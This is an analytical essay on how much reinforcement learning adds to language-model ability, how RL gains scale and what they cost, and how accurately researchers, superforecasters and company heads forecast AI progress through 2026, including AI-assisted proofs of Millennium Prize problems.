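*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the most careful accounting so far, attributes little of the progress to new ability. It compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the reasoning models they started from, on mathematics and physics. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether a model finished before the limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap without further training when allowed longer answers. Where the starting models already had enough space to finish, the gain came from being right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that seemed to show new ability and confirmed it in only 3.5% of them.

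Two other results from autumn 2026 are consistent with this. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 school mathematics problems after training that it had got wrong before, but its base version solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

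Yue and colleagues therefore seem mostly right about short problems and fairly small open models. It is less clear whether their conclusion applies to the longest training runs at the largest companies, because nobody outside those companies can sample their base models.

The distinction between teaching a model new skills and making its existing skills more reliable also matters less as tasks get longer. If a task takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises success on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps. The base model could do the task in principle, but a user would have to pay for about a million attempts and then recognise the one that worked.

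### How far can the gains go?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning. Their results fit a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the score after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. M is the computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M produces 91% of the gain and a hundred times M produces 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

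The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a long training run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. So the returns to this training diminish, and developers can forecast how.

But each ceiling applies only to one model, one set of questions and one method. Calculating some of the model's probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, reports that a larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. A developer who reaches a ceiling can change the model or the questions, much as a developer who runs short of text can change the data.

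Microsoft AI describes its gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. This needn't conflict with the curve that Khatri and colleagues reported, because the middle of that curve looks nearly straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Cheng and colleagues derived both shapes from the same theory. They found that how well either shape predicts later training depends on the subject and the mix of questions.

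### Ord's argument about cost

Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning will soon stop producing useful gains. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, only about half the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time. To match that larger gain, OpenAI would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more.

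Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started out spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord therefore expected one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, in the preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his forecast was "another jump or two".

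An earlier essay by Ord, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), suggests why reinforcement learning needs so much compute. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, an answer of 10,000 tokens may give it at most one bit, which is whether the answer was right. That is about 30,000 times less per token, and the gap widens on longer tasks. Ord concedes that the one bit may be far more useful, since much of the web is hardly worth learning. The comparison also can't explain by itself why each tenfold increase in compute adds so little. A constant disadvantage would raise the compute needed for every gain without changing how much each tenfold increase adds, so the disadvantage would have to grow during training.

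Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but calls the evidence thin, because the charts have few points and outsiders have to estimate the slopes by eye. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method produced gains more than twice as fast as a standard one, so OpenAI's early slope may be a poor guide to later models. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same.

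Ord also suggested that the field may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. That conclusion has held up poorly, because he assumed that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again a few months later. His narrower claim about reinforcement learning is hard to check while companies keep the size of their training runs secret.

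### An estimate of the share

The best available number comes from Ivanov's November 2026 analysis of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a simple formula:

score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The last term measures how much better a model is than an earlier one with an equally good base. It came to 6.9 points a year, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

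This share covers everything that base-model loss leaves out, including other post-training and longer working time as well as reinforcement learning. It excludes the largest single step, the move to reasoning models, because all 19 models had already made it. On Anthropic's version of the index, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, which would be about three years' progress at Ivanov's rate. Ivanov doubts that anyone can safely apply the figure to closed models, and 19 models over 18 months is a small sample.

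OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, so the share of the company's progress that comes from outside pretraining has probably fallen since then.

Pachocki's proposal to compare companies by their base models' loss makes most sense if reinforcement learning mainly draws on abilities that models gained in pretraining. Tang and colleagues got a higher ceiling from a larger base model, which supports that view. Ivanov's result fits it too if developers are still learning to use abilities that base models already had. In that case, gains at a fixed loss should eventually stop. If they continue for several more years, loss will become a poor guide to what a model can do.

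The progress is also hard to divide into shares because the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. DeepSeek used less than 4% extra computation to achieve R1-Zero's large gain on AIME, but the same training would have achieved nothing on a base model that never solved a problem.

### Were the forecasters right or wrong?

One interpretation of this history is that the forecasters were right that pretraining alone would not be enough, and companies had to find something else. Another is that they were wrong, because the same kind of model kept improving while still writing one token at a time. Each interpretation implies predictions that someone could have written down in early 2024.

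| Reading | What it would have predicted | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone would not be enough | Larger base models would gain little at hard reasoning, and smaller models with another kind of training would beat them | GPT-4.5 lost to the small o3-mini at mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning became standard |
| Token-by-token models had much further to go | Scores on new and difficult problems would keep rising without a change of architecture | Scores kept rising, and the leading models very probably still write one token at a time |

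Both sets of predictions are compatible, and both largely came true. Which set to judge a forecast by depends on what the forecaster claimed. Sutskever's forecast that other methods would take over from pretraining fits the first row. LeCun's claim that autoregressive models were doomed could be right only if the predictions in the second row were wrong, though he can fairly say that he doubted early on that scaling alone would be enough.

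The evidence for even the first row is mostly from 2024 and 2025. Base models have improved a lot since then, and no leading company has shown how its newest one performs without reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-6.2 Astra's base model only enough extra training to follow instructions, then comparing it with o3 on mathematics problems that were in neither model's training data. If the base model did better, pretraining would also have reached o3's level on such problems, about a year and a half later.

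## Were forecasts of a stall less accurate than other forecasts about AI?

Anyone who said in 2024 that language models had stopped improving was badly wrong, but most forecasters who expected progress to continue also greatly underestimated it. The heads of AI companies usually overestimated it.

### How Benjamin Todd scored the forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' forecasts against about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company heads were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

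Todd also scored his own forecasts. He founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. The finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress suits that view, though it counts against his own forecasts.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd also checked *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast progress.

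| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
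| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a similar set for programming. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both. Todd's FrontierMath forecast missed the September 2026 score by 62 percentage points. A forecast in December 2024 that no model would ever beat the 24% OpenAI had just reported for o3 would have missed it by 70.

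Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. On an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 is the only one that may prove too high.

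Another group of forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and models reached 82%. Timing helped them on FrontierMath, because some answered after o3 was announced and gave much higher numbers than those who answered before. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median of the earlier forecasts by the end of 2024.

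The ranking of groups also varies. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd says AI had passed three hours in April.

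Forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by 2026. Consistent with this, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who analyzed an earlier forecasting tournament found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue, however, has grown faster than almost anyone expected.

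### Thirty years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences forecast when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. The list has seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd gives the researchers' median forecast as about 2054.

AI did it 21 months later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing how fluids move can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean for a computer to check. The company had run an internal model on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, using up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium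 Prize problem* (2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

OpenAI's proof covers a fluid driven by an outside force. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the forced and unforced problems among those resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

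On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked every step the next day with several different programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge had guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

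Between the two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians recorded their reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the work deeply creative. This is hard to explain if the model only repeats what it has read, although the technique came from people.

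The expert panel had been less pessimistic than the 2024 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives its median expert's chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, as 60% by 2040. For 2027 the figure was only 10%, and Todd's was 7%. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. For an event that happened, the scores are

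(1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 for the panel, and (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86 for Todd

A forecaster who had ruled the event out would score 1, and one who had given it a 50% chance would score 0.25. This is only one event, though, and events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Very few people predicted it correctly. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

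How such questions resolve depends a good deal on their wording. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof would fail the first condition because Alpöge steered it, and OpenAI's proof can't count until a journal publishes it.

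Researchers' long-range forecasts also vary with the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Taken at face value, the 2047 estimate and the later survey's 2054 estimate imply that machines would outperform people at everything seven years before solving one famous problem in mathematics. Different people answered the two surveys, but it is hard to believe that either group had a settled view.

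Researchers have done better on nearer and more concrete milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey of 352 researchers from six or seven years earlier and judged their forecasts for 32 specific achievements about right overall.

### Did researchers think scaling would be enough?

None of those surveys asked about a stall. The closest question comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The AAAI asked members of its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Of those who answered, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder also covered this result in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving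 AGI*.

The question allows for years of further progress that falls short of general intelligence, but people often quote the result as though three quarters of researchers had predicted that language models would stop improving. The question has no date, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute the majority. It also refers to all current approaches, which by early 2025 included reasoning models, so it isn't only about pretraining.

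The sample is also limited. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may describe many fewer than 475 people. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example.

Respondents' opinions about reasoning are easier to test. Symbolic AI means programs that follow explicit rules, such as logic solvers, and 61.8% said it would have to make up at least half of a system for that system to reason at a human level. The olympiad results and the proofs of 2026 make that estimate look too high, at least for mathematics. A respondent who gave that answer could reply that Lean is itself a symbolic program, and that mathematicians trusted the Riemann proof only because Lean had checked it. That is a fair point about trust, but Lean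 did not find the proof.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some builders were wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and found that only one had come true.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
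| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Came true |

Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule of thumb for company heads. He was wrong about 2025, but agents now write much of the world's software. Musk's forecast was much further off, because even in December 2026 no system was better than every person at everything. If stall forecasters have to answer for their errors, Amodei and Musk should too, because they made the same kind of error. A company that had dismissed its programmers in early 2025 because of Amodei's forecast would have regretted it.

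The Ledger suggests that AI forecasts are usually hype, and Todd's scorecard suggests the opposite. Both can be accurate because they contain different sorts of forecast. A forecast that AI will do something by a certain date can be wrong only if it expects progress too soon. If AI gets there three years early, the forecast still counts as correct. A forecast of a number, such as 32% on FrontierMath, can be too high or too low. A collection of bold claims with deadlines will therefore show optimists' mistakes but hardly ever pessimists'. The Ledger includes LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away, which is still pending.

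A forecast's grade also depends on the measure used. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, and that people should stop training for the job. The Ledger graded him on whether radiologists had lost their jobs. Their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the advice was poor, but the increase doesn't show whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

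Other forecasts of fast progress were for dates that have not yet arrived. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that human-level AI would arrive within about five years. The year in the scenario's title was the one its authors thought most likely, and their medians were later. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers thought it extreme.

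### Who gains from each forecast?

LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that are betting on alternatives to today's language models. In June 2026 LeCun warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. Investors who believed him might well prefer his company, AMI Labs, which had raised about $1 billion.

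Those who forecast continued progress have far more money at stake. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes Anthropic's sale of shares to the public as the biggest in history. The share price depends on the belief that models will keep improving, and investors ask the company's leaders whether they will. University researchers have a smaller stake. Few of them can afford to train a leading model, so their own work matters more if scaling won't be enough.

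An interest makes a statement less informative without making it less likely to be true. Suppose a founder would say "scaling is finished" 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A listener who began at even odds should move only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The founder's word is almost no evidence here, but it doesn't lower the listener's confidence below 50% either. The listener has to look at evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as a loss curve, a test on fresh problems or a proof that anyone can run through a checker.

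Interests can also follow from beliefs. LeCun was already arguing against language models when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on building them. He probably founded AMI Labs because he held that view. Many people likewise joined OpenAI or Anthropic because they expected scaling to work.

Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Two examples are Sutskever's correction that scaling "won't stall" and Pichai's admission that the easy gains were gone.

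### Who changed their minds in 2026?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the clearest reversals. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

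Professional forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts now thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also shortened its forecasts in November. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

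In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when an AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that sceptics now treat each achievement as something nobody had doubted, then name a new one that would change their minds. This is a fair criticism of anyone who named mathematics as the test in advance. It is a weaker criticism of someone who always cared more about robots, and people do sometimes learn that a milestone meant less than they had supposed, as many did when computers beat humans at chess.

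LeCun is a mixed case, since his claims have narrowed but his conclusion about human-level AI is the same as it was in 2023.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is cautious by the standards of late 2026, but Erdil was not forecasting a stall. His median date is 14 years earlier than the date researchers in 2024 had given for solving a single famous problem in mathematics.
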